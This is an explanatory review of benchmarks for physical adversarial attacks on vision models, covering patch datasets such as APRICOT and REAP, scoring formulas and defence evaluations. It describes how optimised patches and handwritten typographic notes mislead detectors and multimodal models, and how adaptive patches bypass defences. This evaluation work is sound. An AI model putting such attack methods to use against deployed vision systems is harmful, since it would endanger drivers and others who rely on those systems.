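# Shared Benchmarks and Test Protocols for Physical Adversarial Attacks

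## What a physical adversarial test measures and why results were hard to compare

A physical adversarial attack changes an object or scene before a camera captures it, causing a computer-vision model to err. An attacker might stick a printed pattern on a stop sign so that a car's software misses the sign, or wear a T-shirt that hides them from a surveillance system. In a digital attack, the attacker instead edits the pixels of an image the camera has already taken, usually by amounts too small for a person to notice. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022), a survey since extended to 2025, traces physical attacks back to 2016 and covers 151 papers on these attacks and the defences against them.

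Most groups tested their attacks with their own printers, cameras and test locations, so readers could seldom tell which of two attacks was stronger. Since 2019, several groups have published shared tests to make results easier to compare. Judging those tests requires understanding how a pattern on a computer leads to a mistake by a model, and what the usual scores measure.

### Detectors and patches

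Most of the shared tests concern object detectors, models that draw boxes around the objects in an image and name them. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how these detectors work. The detector first proposes many candidate boxes. Each has an objectness score, which estimates whether the box holds any object, and a score for every class the detector can recognize. The product of the two is the confidence, and the detector drops boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold. It then removes duplicates by keeping only the box with the higher confidence when two overlap too much. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together.

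An adversarial patch is a pattern confined to one area that drives these scores in the wrong direction. The attacker typically starts with random noise, then repeatedly pastes it onto training images, runs the detector and adjusts the pixels. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hiding attacks, which make the detector miss a real object, from appearing attacks, which make it report an object that is not there.

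In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the model and calculate how each pixel of the patch changes the model's scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot inspect the model, and either learns from its outputs or builds the patch on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target.

### From pattern to print to camera image

Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, a benchmark that tests detectors in simulated scenes with identical conditions, write the output of a physically attacked detector as

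f(x + T_P2D(T_D2P(δ)))

Here f is the detector, x the clean image and δ the pattern as a computer file. T_D2P turns the file into a thing in the world, for instance by printing it. T_P2D turns that thing back into pixels when a camera photographs it. A digital attack skips both steps, and the detector receives x + δ. (The plus sign is loose for patches, since a patch replaces the pixels beneath it.)

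Printing and photographing the pattern both damage it. A printer has fewer colours than a screen, so attackers often penalise colours that it cannot reproduce. They often also penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The camera's lens and image processor alter the pattern again, as do distance, angle and light. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that neighbouring colours blend when a distant patch covers fewer pixels, which wipes out the fine detail that much of the attack depends on.

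The standard countermeasure is Expectation over Transformation (EoT). The attacker optimizes the patch over many random changes of size, rotation and lighting, in the hope that it will survive similar changes in the world. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, a collection of photographs of printed patches, give the formula for an appearing attack:

p̂ = argmin_p E_{x∼X, t∼T} [ L(f(t(x, p)), y′) ]

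The best patch p̂ has the smallest average loss over random draws of a background image x and a transformation t. For each draw, the patch p is placed in the image according to t, and the loss L measures how far the detector's output is from the false class y′ that the attacker wants. Braunegg and colleagues used every rotation from 0° to 360° and sizes from 5 to 50 percent of the image. EoT prepares a patch only for the transformations its designer included, and randomly rotating a flat picture poorly approximates how a sign's appearance changes as someone walks around it.

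Even with EoT, patches can be much less effective in physical tests than in digital ones. When Braunegg and colleagues digitally pasted patches made for the detector Faster R-CNN into images, 50% of them made it report the intended false object, compared with 17% in photographs of the printed patches. Printing and photography explain only part of the drop, because the photographed patches were also smaller. They generally filled about 2% of the image, while the pasted ones filled 5% to 25%.

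### Why results did not line up

The two transformations depend on the equipment and the place. In *REAP*, a benchmark that renders patches into real photographs of road signs, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) complain that researchers photographed their patches from different angles and distances and in different light, and sometimes used different printers. They say such ad-hoc tests serve only as a proof of concept and make it impossible to compare results across papers.

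The camera's position can greatly change a patch's measured success rate. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. The target was an image classifier, a model that names the main object without drawing a box around it. Within one metre, the patches succeeded in 62.57% of photographs taken less than 15° off centre, 30.22% of those between 15° and 45°, and 0.19% of those beyond 45°. Two teams testing the same patch from different angles could therefore report very different success rates. A reader could not correct for the angle afterwards with a simple rule, because at one to three metres the angles beyond 45° gave the highest rate of all, 66.89%. The overall success rate of 45.26% depends on how many photographs were taken at each combination of distance and angle.

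The choice of victim model, the detector under attack, matters about as much. Bagley and colleagues took a well-known patch that hides people from the detector YOLOv2 and pasted it into a standard set of test photographs. On a scale where 100 means no effect, YOLOv2's score fell to 24.97, while the score of YOLOv5x, a larger and newer model in the same family, fell only to 80.65. If two papers each reported one of these scores, they would seem to describe different patches.

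Hingun and colleagues object that physical tests usually involve too few images for statistical conclusions. If a patch works in 8 of 10 independent photographs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 49% to 94%. With 800 successes in 1,000, it runs from about 77% to 82%. Filming a video produces more images, but successive frames are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from one walk past a camera provide much less evidence than a thousand separate trials.

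Lian and colleagues add further obstacles. Physical experiments take a lot of time and money, and it is nearly impossible to reproduce the same conditions twice outdoors. They show comparison photographs in which the viewing angle and shadows changed along with the attack, so the problem arises even within a single study. The losses from printing a pattern and capturing it on camera are hard to control or predict. Attacks have also moved from flat patches to patterns that cover a whole car, and it is unclear how to compare the two fairly.

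Recent work still has much of this variety. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) tests one printed patch for bottles under four conditions, at 40 to 54 cm, and reports the detector's top prediction for each. Zheng and colleagues took 540 frames with one phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres. Bagley and colleagues worked at 2 to 9 metres and averaged the highest detection score per frame. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) gives digital results for seven detectors and a demonstration of the physical attack. Each test may suit its own purpose, but nobody could rank the attacks from the published numbers.

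Selective reporting makes attacks harder to compare, because readers need to see the failures as well as the successes. Bagley and colleagues criticize earlier papers for presenting isolated successes, yet they also ran black-box tests in the physical world and omitted the results because they "were not good enough to be reported".

Research on defences has all of these problems, and its results also depend on which attacks are used to test the defence. Zheng and colleagues found that earlier studies of defences differed in their parameters, attacks and patch placement, so a defence could look strong because it had faced a weak attack.

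### What the scores count

Even if two groups used the same patch, camera and detector, they could publish different numbers because they could score the same outputs differently. Cao and colleagues list nine earlier patch attacks. Five of the papers report only mean average precision, one reports only an attack success rate, and three report both.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the usual accuracy score for detectors, and a successful hiding attack lowers it. A predicted box counts as a true positive (TP) if it has the right class and overlaps the real object enough, commonly with an IoU of at least 0.5. Other predictions are false positives (FP), and objects without a matching box are false negatives (FN). Precision is the share of predictions that are right, TP/(TP + FP). Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, TP/(TP + FN). Lowering the confidence threshold raises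 recall and tends to reduce precision. The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

The false negative rate is a simpler metric. It is the share of real objects that the detector misses, or 1 minus recall. Hingun and colleagues note that it is easy to interpret but depends on the chosen confidence and overlap thresholds, so they also report mAP.

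The attack success rate (ASR) sounds simpler still, but it has no single formula. In REAP it is the share of objects detected without the patch that the detector loses once the patch is there:

ASR = (objects detected clean and lost with the patch) / (objects detected clean)

In PADetBench it is the relative fall in a whole-dataset score:

ASR = 1 − M_attack / M_clean

M can be mAP or mean average recall, so even this one formula can give several answers for the same images.

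The two formulas can give different results for the same test, as an invented example shows. Without a patch, a detector finds 90 of 100 signs. With the patch, it loses 45 of those 90 but finds 5 that it had missed before, because changing the image can raise a borderline score as well as lower it. That leaves 50 signs found. The REAP formula gives 45/90 = 50%, while the PADetBench formula, with simple recall as M, gives 1 − 0.50/0.90 = 44%. The results differ only because the REAP formula ignores the 5 newly found signs and the PADetBench formula subtracts them from the 45 lost. The false negative rate rises from 10% to 50%. Yuan and Zhang would call this increase of 40 percentage points the "attack gain", the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it.

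None of these figures separates the effect of the adversarial pattern from the effect of covering part of the object. To separate them, a test needs a control, such as a blank or random pattern of the same size in the same place. In digital tests by Bagley and colleagues, a patch of random pixels lowered the detector DETR's score from 100 to 77.68, while the well-known adversarial patch lowered it to 51.22. Nearly half of the apparent damage therefore did not depend on the adversarial pattern.

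The definition of success can matter more than the formula. On the same photographs, Braunegg and colleagues measured a 17% success rate when Faster R-CNN had to report the intended false object, and 43% when any false object at the patch counted. For hiding attacks, Cao and colleagues argue that both mAP and ASR overstate the danger. A patch may split one good box around a pedestrian into several poor ones, or shrink it to the upper body. If no box reaches the overlap threshold, the person counts as missed, although a car that detects half a pedestrian would still brake. Under their alternative score, a person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches them. This strict rule makes sense for collisions but suits other uses less well, such as a system that has to identify which sign is in view.

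### Four kinds of shared test

The shared tests differ in which parts of f(x + T_P2D(T_D2P(δ))) they hold fixed. A test that uses a set of photographs fixes everything except the detector. Rendering uses real scenes but computes the effects of printing and photography, while a simulator computes the scene as well. In a protocol with real objects, testers use a real camera and control the surroundings by hand.

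The patches in a set of photographs were made for particular older models, so they can test a new detector only as a black-box target. Nobody can redesign the photographed patches to get around a new defence.

| Kind of test | What is fixed | New attack? | New detector? | New defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of printed attacks (Braunegg and colleagues) | Patches, scenes, cameras and viewpoints | No | Yes | Yes, against the old patches only |
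| Rendering into real photographs (Hingun and colleagues) | Photographs, and the position, angle and light for each patch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulation (Lian and colleagues) | Virtual scene, camera positions, weather and light | Yes, once imported into the simulator | Yes | Yes |
| Protocol with real objects (Bagley and colleagues) | Target objects, patch position, distances, angles and room light | Yes, with new recordings | Yes | Yes |

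## Testing with shared photographs of printed attacks

The easiest of these tests to run uses a shared set of photographs. Someone else has already printed the attacks and photographed them in real places, so a user only has to download the images, run a detector on them and count its errors. Every team that does this tests on identical images. The main example is APRICOT, a set of 1,011 phone photographs of printed patches in public places. Researchers at the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, collected it in the summer of 2019.

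### Making the photographs

APRICOT contains only appearing attacks. Braunegg and colleagues chose ten target classes for the false objects: apple, backpack, bottle, cat, clock, laptop, microwave, person, potted plant and suitcase. They attacked three detectors, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet, all trained on COCO, a large public collection of labelled everyday photographs. They made one square and one round patch for each pairing of class and detector, for a total of 60 patches.

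The team created the patches by adapting ShapeShifter, an earlier method for making adversarial stop signs. They dropped its limits on shape and colour and optimized each patch with EoT over random COCO backgrounds. They printed all 60 patches at 10 inches across, using one type of printer and one type of matte card, so the set gives no information about other printers or materials.

Twenty volunteers each received three random patches and photographed them in at least five public locations, indoors and outdoors, at whatever distances and angles they liked. Each patch has between 10 and 42 photographs, with a median of 15. Twenty people with three patches each account for all 60 patches, so each patch had only one photographer. A patch may therefore look weak because its photographer stood far away. Photographs by the same person are also not independent, so a confidence interval for an APRICOT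 score should be computed by resampling whole photographers rather than single images.

Three annotators estimated the camera angle by eye from each photograph, as nobody had measured it on the spot. They classed each photograph as nearly head-on (less than 5° off), angled (5° to 45°) or severely angled (more than 45°). All three agreed on about 70% of the images, and the most common judgement settled the rest. They classed 39.1% of the photographs as head-on, 59.5% as angled and 1.5% as severely angled. The last group has only 15 photographs, too few to show how patches behave at steep angles. The annotators also marked the photographs in which the card had bent, about a quarter of the total.

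The development set has 138 photographs of six patches for tuning a method, and the test set has 873 photographs of the other 54 patches for reporting results. Different volunteers photographed the two sets. If the same people had contributed to both, a defence could have done well on the test set by learning the look of photographs from one person's phone or neighbourhood.

APRICOT has no training set and no photographs without a patch. Braunegg and colleagues suggest adding COCO images as clean examples, which makes about 2.5% of the mixture adversarial. This works for counting false alarms from software that locates patches. It is riskier for software that labels whole images as attacked or clean, because the COCO images came from other cameras and photographers, and the software could score well by recognizing an image's source.

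### Counting an error

An APRICOT score is the share of photographs in which the detector makes at least one error at the patch. Braunegg and colleagues call such an error a fooling event, and they call it targeted if the detector names the class that the patch was built to produce. If P is the box that annotators drew around the patch, a predicted box d counts when

confidence(d) > 0.30, IoU(d, P) ≥ 0.10, and area(d) ≤ 2 × area(P)

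The overlap threshold is much lower than the usual 0.5 because a patch often causes the detector to predict a cluster of small boxes inside it, and those are false objects too. When a box lies inside the patch, its IoU is the fraction of the patch it covers, so the rule counts any such box that covers at least a tenth of the patch. Raising the threshold to 0.5 reduced the success rates only slightly, because there was usually a larger box along with the small ones.

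A low overlap threshold could also count correct detections as fooling events. For example, a detector may correctly report a bench with a patch on it. If the bench's box contains the whole patch and is ten times as large, the IoU is still 0.10, and the detection would count as a fooling event. Braunegg and colleagues therefore discarded every box more than twice as large as the patch. They needed this crude rule because they had not labelled the ordinary objects in the photographs. Their current download includes those labels, so users can now check whether a box matches a real bench. Scores calculated this way are not comparable with the published ones, so users should also report the score under the old rule.

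The confidence threshold of 0.30 has a weaker justification. It was the default in the software library that supplied the three detectors, and Braunegg and colleagues found that objects falsely detected at patches had a similar spread of confidence scores to other detections. A detector that gives low scores to everything will look robust at a fixed threshold, even if the patches affect it as much as they affect other detectors.

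The set also has no control photographs of blank or randomly coloured cards in the same places, so nobody can tell how many of the untargeted errors come from the adversarial pattern. Detectors often reported round patches as frisbees, doughnuts or umbrellas and square ones as televisions, handbags or books, which suggests that many of the errors do not come from the pattern. A cardboard disc with any bright pattern might have been mistaken for a frisbee. Targeted success is better evidence of the adversarial pattern's effect, because a detector is unlikely to mistake a plain card for a microwave.

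### The 2019 results

The success rates are now mainly of historical interest because the patches and detectors date from 2019 or earlier. Braunegg and colleagues found that white-box attacks succeeded less often in the photographs than with pasted patches against all three detectors, but the photographed patches were also smaller.

The published breakdown by patch size lets readers roughly separate the effect of size from the effects of printing and recapture. Patches filled less than 10% of the image in a third of the pasted cases but in 94% of the photographs. The last column below shows the average of the digital success rates for each size class, weighted by the mix of sizes in the photographs. This is an estimate of how well the pasted patches would have done if they had been as small as the photographed ones.

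| Detector and its own patches | Pasted, all sizes | Photographed, all sizes | Pasted, under 10% of image | Photographed, under 10% of image | Pasted, reweighted to the photographs' sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% | 9% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% | 8% |

Size alone could explain the whole drop for Faster R-CNN and SSD, and most of it for RetinaNet. Even within the smallest size class, the photographed patches were at a disadvantage, since they mostly filled about 2% of the image and the pasted ones filled at least 5%. The drop from 50% to 17% therefore doesn't measure how much printing and recapture weaken an attack. The results don't show that printing and recapture have no effect either, because the numbers are small, the backgrounds differ and each patch had one photographer. Measuring the effect would require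 the same patch at the same size and place in the same scene, once pasted and once printed.

Black-box results were erratic. Patches made for SSD caused Faster R-CNN to detect their target class in 14% of photographs, a higher rate than for SSD itself. Patches made for RetinaNet did so in only 1%. If any false object detected at the patch counts as a success, the rates over all 1,011 photographs were 38% for Faster R-CNN, 31% for RetinaNet and 17% for SSD, though these figures have the control problem described above.

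### Finding the patches

The photographs are probably more useful for testing software that detects patches than for measuring how dangerous the patches are. Braunegg and colleagues tried three approaches on the test set.

They first trained a detector to draw boxes around patches. They had no training photographs, so they pasted new adversarial patches into COCO images and trained on those. On the real photographs, the detector reached an average precision of 0.943 at an IoU of 0.5 when it had also learned to find ordinary objects, and 0.739 when it had learned to find only patches. Training on ordinary objects apparently reduced its false alarms.

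In the control experiment, a detector trained in the same way on shapes filled with random noise scored 0.936, almost the same as the detector trained on adversarial patches. Shape, colour and busy texture were enough to find the patches, and the highest-scoring false alarms were mostly colourful, textured objects. Training on adversarial patches helped a little more when the test required tighter boxes, where the scores were 0.686 for adversarial patches and 0.635 for noise. A high score on APRICOT is therefore weak evidence that a detector would find a patch designed to look like an ordinary picture.

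The next approach examined an object detector's detections to identify those that a patch had caused. On the test photographs, a Faster R-CNN model made 4,428 detections with a confidence above 0.30, and 273 of them were fooling events. The researchers measured how unusual the model's internal representation of each detection was for its predicted class. They also switched off random parts of the network and recorded how much the class scores changed. Both measures helped identify fooling events, but combining them worked only marginally better than using the score changes alone. This kind of defence can flag a patch only after the patch has fooled the detector. There were too few fooling events to set a separate threshold for each object class, since only four classes had ten or more.

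The third approach used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and did not use the object detector. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary COCO images and then rebuilt each photograph in windows of 32 by 32 pixels. It rebuilt patches badly, so a large error suggested a patch, but it also rebuilt leaves badly, which caused false alarms.

Some defences try to outline a patch exactly and erase it, and APRICOT's rectangular boxes are too coarse to judge how well they do this. *Segment and Complete* (2021) introduces APRICOT-Mask, which adds pixel-level outlines and more accurate boxes for the same photographs. Three annotators drew the outlines, which were then reviewed manually.

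### The frozen-attack problem

Since nobody can change the photographed patches, APRICOT cannot test new attacks or attackers who adapt to a defence. A new detector that is not fooled by any APRICOT patch may still be vulnerable to patches made for it, as SSD's results illustrate. Across 680 photographs of patches made for the other two detectors, SSD reported the target class at a rate that rounds to zero. Patches made for SSD, however, succeeded in 6% of their photographs, and in 41% of the 22 photographs where they filled 10% to 20% of the image.

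Zheng and colleagues, whose own APDE dataset belongs with the rendered tests, consider APRICOT insufficient for judging how robust a defence is because it does not sort patches by detector and covers too few kinds of attack. The first objection is mistaken, since Braunegg and colleagues record in the annotation files which detector each patch was made for. The second is fair, because all 60 patches come from one method and none is a hiding attack.

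The gap between a frozen attack and an adaptive one can be very large. Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, propose a defence that inserts a small picture, such as a zebra, next to a place where the detector may have missed a person. They train this picture, which they call a canary, so that the detector finds it in a clean image but misses it when an adversarial patch is nearby. The defence treats a missed canary as a sign of an attack.

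The first test of the canary used 100 images with patches that attacked only the detector, YOLOv8. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when a defence flags every attack without a false alarm. The canary scored 1.000, and an earlier defence that surrounds the image with a specially trained frame scored 0.975.

They then optimized new patches for 488 images against the detector and the defence together. Of these patches, 338 (69%) got past a single canary in a fixed position, and 357 (73%) got past the frame. When the defence chose at random among three canaries and two positions, no patch fully bypassed it, even after more than 900 hours of computation. The fixed canary already had a perfect score on the frozen attacks, so testing on those images alone could not have shown the benefit of the random choice.

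One remedy is to leave space in the image for a new patch. Armory's *Adversarial Datasets*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that tests models under attack, describes a successor to APRICOT called Dynamic APRICOT. Each of its images contains a green panel, which the software covers with a patch generated during the test. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, an attack called Masked PGD achieved its target in 99% of cases both with and without a defence. Another, Robust DPatch, succeeded in 56% without the defence and 61% with it. These rates are far above those in the APRICOT photographs, but they measure something different because the patches were never printed or photographed.

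### Shirts and hand-held patches

Two later sets cover attacks that hide people from detectors, which APRICOT left out. In *BadPatch*, Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024) used an image generator to make patches that resemble ordinary pictures, in square and irregular shapes. They printed nine designs on T-shirts and, with the help of 20 participants, took 1,131 photographs in places such as a laboratory, a cafeteria, a subway station and a shopping mall. Some photographs show one person and others show more than ten. The released set, AdvT-shirt-1K, has a bounding box for every person and patch, so a user can count how many wearers a detector misses. In principle, it is also a harder test for patch finders that look for garish squares.

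Wang and colleagues tested only one detector on these photographs, YOLOv5s, and report that the shirts helped people evade it. Collecting and labelling the images took six months, during which the team refined its method several times, so the nine shirts may not all use the same version of the attack.

They also do not mention photographs of the same people in ordinary printed shirts, and their digital tests show why that control matters. Against YOLOv5s, a patch optimized for that detector had a success rate of 69.9%, compared with 35.0% for the original picture before optimization and 15.5% for a plain grey patch. The unoptimized picture therefore achieved half of the apparent effect, which a comparison with grey alone would have hidden.

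To test defences, Feng and colleagues took 1,960 pictures of people holding a printed patch and 1,960 of people without one, in 14 situations, with equal numbers of indoor and outdoor scenes. The attacked images cover four attack methods and two detectors, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, with 280 photographs for each combination they tested. The clean photographs give a fairer count of false alarms than COCO images would, because they show the same kinds of scene as the attacked ones. The team has released the images and its code.

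The attack success rate in this set is a poor guide to how often a patch held at random would work, because Feng and colleagues carefully adjusted the position, size and angle of the patches to get as many adversarial images as possible. That is reasonable for testing a defence, because a defence can only be tested against attacks.

A good result on one set of photographs may not carry over to another. The defence from *Segment and Complete* had performed well on APRICOT, but it flagged none of this set's 280 photographs of printed patches from AdvPatch, a widely used hiding attack, and so had an F1 of 0.000. On images with digitally pasted AdvPatch patches, it scored 0.952. The printer and camera may not have caused the failure, because Feng and colleagues had retrained the defence on AdvPatch patches and suspect that it did well digitally by recognizing patches it had already seen. Photographs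 are also not always the harder test. ObjectSeeker, a defence that runs the detector on many crops of the image, scored higher on the photographs (0.929) than on the pasted patches (0.720).

### Handwritten words

Models that combine images and language can read text in images, which exposes them to a much simpler physical attack, called a typographic attack. For example, a note with the word "taxi" beside a clock may lead such a model to call the clock a taxi. The attacker needs a pen instead of an optimized pattern. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,162 photographs of such attacks. Nine contributors wrote unrelated English words on sticky notes, placed them next to objects in homes, shops and traffic settings, and photographed them with nine different smartphones. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases, including some that matter for driving,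 such as "no left turn".

SCAM has the matched conditions that APRICOT lacks. Each photograph has a clean version, NoSCAM, in which the researchers painted over the writing in the colour of the note, leaving the note in place and removing only the word. In a third version, SynthSCAM, they digitally added the same word back in a standard typeface, matching the colour of the ink. Comparing the three versions shows how much effect the word itself has and whether digital writing is a fair substitute for handwriting.

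Each model chooses between two answers, the object and the written word. Chat models receive both options and must pick one. For models such as CLIP, which rate how well a caption fits an image, the label with the higher rating counts as the answer. Guessing would score 50%, so a lower score means that the model chose the written word more often than the object.

Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points on average, and the digital ones by 36. One version of CLIP from OpenAI dropped from 99.2% to 33.9% on the handwritten notes. Models with the same design scored anywhere from 68% to 92%, depending on their training data. Among the chat models, LLaVA-Llama3 8B fell from 98.1% to 39.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 from 99.3% to 91.1% and GPT-4o from 99.5% to 96.8%. Larger models tended to resist better, but there were exceptions. For example, Llama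 3.2 Vision, with 90 billion parameters, scored 71.0%, while a LLaVA model with 34 billion scored 84.9%.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital words are a good substitute for real handwritten ones. Their figures support this better for chat models than for CLIP-type models. In both groups, handwriting and digital text had the same outcome for more than 80% of the images. When the outcomes differed for chat models, only the handwriting worked in 124 images on average, and only the digital text in 96. For CLIP-type models, only the digital text worked in 154 images, and only the handwriting in 18. A digital test would therefore rank attacks on CLIP-type models sensibly but exaggerate the danger.

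The researchers released all three versions with code for running the test. They acknowledge that they used simple prompts and only English words. The forced choice is another simplification, since a model in ordinary use could describe both the clock and the note.

SCAM's words are fixed, like APRICOT's patches, and newer models already score close to the maximum. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, found that GPT-4.1-mini answered 99.1% of SCAM's handwritten cases correctly, but only 54.8% of the cases in another benchmark, in which a model chooses misleading words to suit each image. Qwen2.5-VL, a smaller model with downloadable weights, scored 89.7% and 17.1%. The two benchmarks use different images and questions, so the choice of words may not explain the whole gap. Still, a near-perfect SCAM score does not mean that a model can resist misleading text in general. It also leaves almost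 no room to compare defences. The defence that Lu and colleagues propose raised GPT-4.1-mini's score by half a point on SCAM's handwritten cases and by 21.9 points on the other benchmark.

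## Rendering patches into real photographs

Unlike a fixed set of photographs, rendering lets researchers try a new attack on thousands of existing pictures without printing anything, and redesign a patch to get around a defence. The scene is real, but software simulates printing and photographing the patch. The tests differ mainly in how much of this process they simulate.

*ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) uses minimal rendering. It pastes ten square patches, each designed to make an image classifier report a particular class, such as a banana or an electric guitar, onto the same 5,000 photographs, producing 50,000 test images. The software rotates and shifts each patch at random but never changes its brightness or its size, which is always 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. A patch in a dim room therefore looks as bright as one in sunlight. Patches may also float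 in mid-air or cover the object that the classifier is supposed to name.

Pintor and colleagues tested 127 classifiers on the set and describe the evaluation as approximate but fast. In a control test with random patches, classifiers' accuracy increased linearly with their accuracy on clean images, so a larger drop than this relationship predicts suggests an effect of the adversarial pattern. Classifiers trained to resist attacks lost about as much accuracy as ordinary ones, but they almost never predicted the attacker's target class. The ten patches come from three older networks (AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet), so the set tests any other model only against transferred attacks.

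### How REAP puts a patch on a sign

REAP renders patches onto traffic signs in real photographs, adjusting each patch to the sign's geometry and lighting. Hingun and colleagues started from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of 20,000 street photographs in which annotators had already marked the pixels belonging to traffic signs. They prepared 14,651 signs in 8,433 of these photographs, storing for each sign a geometric transform that tilts and shrinks a flat patch to match it and two numbers that describe the light.

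Software derives the sign's geometry from the marked pixels by tracing their contour and taking its convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form around the contour. The hull fills in dents where, for example, a branch hides part of the edge. The software then fits an ellipse to the hull or, if the fit is poor, a polygon. A separate classifier predicts the type of sign, and a person inspects any sign whose predicted type disagrees with the fitted shape.

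The next step is to find four keypoints. On a polygon these are chosen corners, and on a round sign, which appears as an ellipse in the photograph, they are the ends of the ellipse's long and short axes. Matching these four points to the same points on the flat sign determines a perspective transform, which can turn a square into any tilted quadrilateral. Triangular signs have only three corners, so they get an affine transform, which can slant and stretch the patch but cannot make its far side smaller than its near side. The researchers checked every annotation by eye.

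REAP gives patch sizes in inches, so it needs the real size of each sign. Hingun and colleagues could not determine this from the photographs, so they assumed the standard American size for expressways. They treated every stop sign as 36 inches wide, but some are 24 or 48 inches. A "10-inch" patch in REAP is therefore 6.7 inches wide on a 24-inch sign and 13.3 inches wide on a 48-inch sign. Signs from other countries add more error.

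The light correction is a straight-line formula for each pixel value of the patch P, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

P_relit = αP + β

β is the 20th percentile of the pixel values on the real sign, with the red, green and blue values pooled, and α is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. Suppose that a sign stands in shade, with a 20th percentile of 0.15 and an 80th percentile of 0.55. Then β = 0.15 and α = 0.40. An orange patch pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 becomes 0.51, 0.35 and 0.19. The pixel is darker, and the difference between its red and blue values has shrunk from 0.80 to 0.32. (These numbers are invented.)

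Finally, the software blends the patch into the photograph:

X′ = M ⊙ P_final + (1 − M) ⊙ X

X is the photograph, P_final is the relit and tilted patch, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. M is a mask that is 1 inside the patch, 0 outside it, and between 0 and 1 along its edge. If M is 0.5 at an edge pixel where the patch's red value is 0.51 and the sign's is 0.45, the result is 0.48. This blending avoids a jagged edge that a detector might respond to.

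All of these steps are differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how changing any pixel of the patch would alter the detector's scores in the finished photograph. A defender can use the same property to generate attacks during training. A full test takes at most about five hours on one graphics card, and the released code works with Detectron2, a widely used library for detectors.

### How close the rendering comes to a real patch

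To check the rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, which gave 44 pairs. They rendered the patch onto each photograph of the bare sign and compared the result with the photograph of the real patch. The root-mean-square error in the positions of the corners was 1.13, presumably in pixels, compared with 1.72 when the patch was only shifted and scaled. The error in pixel values was 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 28 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

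These errors are small, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers marked the keypoints by hand, used the patch's true position when measuring the pixel error, and chose the 20th percentile because it gave the lowest error on the same 44 pairs. Most importantly, they compared corners and pixels rather than detections, so the check does not establish that a detector would make the same mistakes on a rendered patch as on a real one.

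The light correction deserves the most scrutiny because it changes the results far more than the geometry does. On the simpler version of the benchmark, the detector YOLOF had an mAP of 47.4 under attack with the full rendering. Replacing the perspective transform with shifting and scaling lowered this only to 46.0, while leaving out the light correction lowered it to 30.6. The choice of percentiles also matters. The 5th and 95th gave an mAP of 41.7, while the 30th and 70th gave 50.4, because a narrower range leaves the patch with less contrast.

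The formula could also fail on some signs. If black lettering covers less than a fifth of a white sign, both percentiles may fall within the white. Then α is close to zero, and the patch becomes a pale, almost blank square. An average over 44 pairs would not show how often this happens. Users who get a surprisingly low success rate on white signs should check the rendered images before concluding that the detector resisted the attack.

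### How well the patches worked

Hingun and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the detector but only five photographs of each type of sign from which to make a patch. They put the same patch on all the other signs of that type. A sticker that works on every stop sign is a more practical threat than one fitted to a single photograph. The table gives the percentage of signs that each detector missed. The last three rows are for detectors whose training included patches.

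| Detector | No patch | One 10" × 10" patch | One 10" × 20" patch | Two 10" × 20" patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 4.3 | 15.4 | 22.4 | 50.0 |
| YOLOF | 18.5 | 33.7 | 42.7 | 72.8 |
| DINO | 14.1 | 32.0 | 35.4 | 62.8 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 3.1 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 21.0 | 22.5 | 27.1 | 57.7 |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

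The researchers conclude that patches on road signs are less of a threat than previously believed. In support of this, the smallest patch raised the share of signs missed by the ordinary detectors by only 11 to 18 percentage points, and the patches did much worse in the photographs than on computer-drawn signs. But the results for the two large patches do not support the conclusion, because the ordinary detectors missed between half and nearly three quarters of those signs.

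Hingun and colleagues answer that patches this large attract attention. They add that earlier attacks on stop signs covered about as much area, which would explain their high success rates. If so, REAP's results match the earlier work on large patches, and its new finding is that small ones do much worse. A conspicuous patch can still be dangerous, because passers-by may take it for graffiti and a driverless car may have nobody on board watching the signs.

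Some of the misses may come simply from covering the sign rather than from the adversarial pattern. On a 36-inch stop sign, the small patch covers about 9% of the face, and the two large patches together cover about 37%. On the smallest rectangular signs, which measure 18 by 24 inches, the combined area of two large patches is over 90% of the sign's area. The results don't include blank patches of the same size, so the two effects can't be separated.

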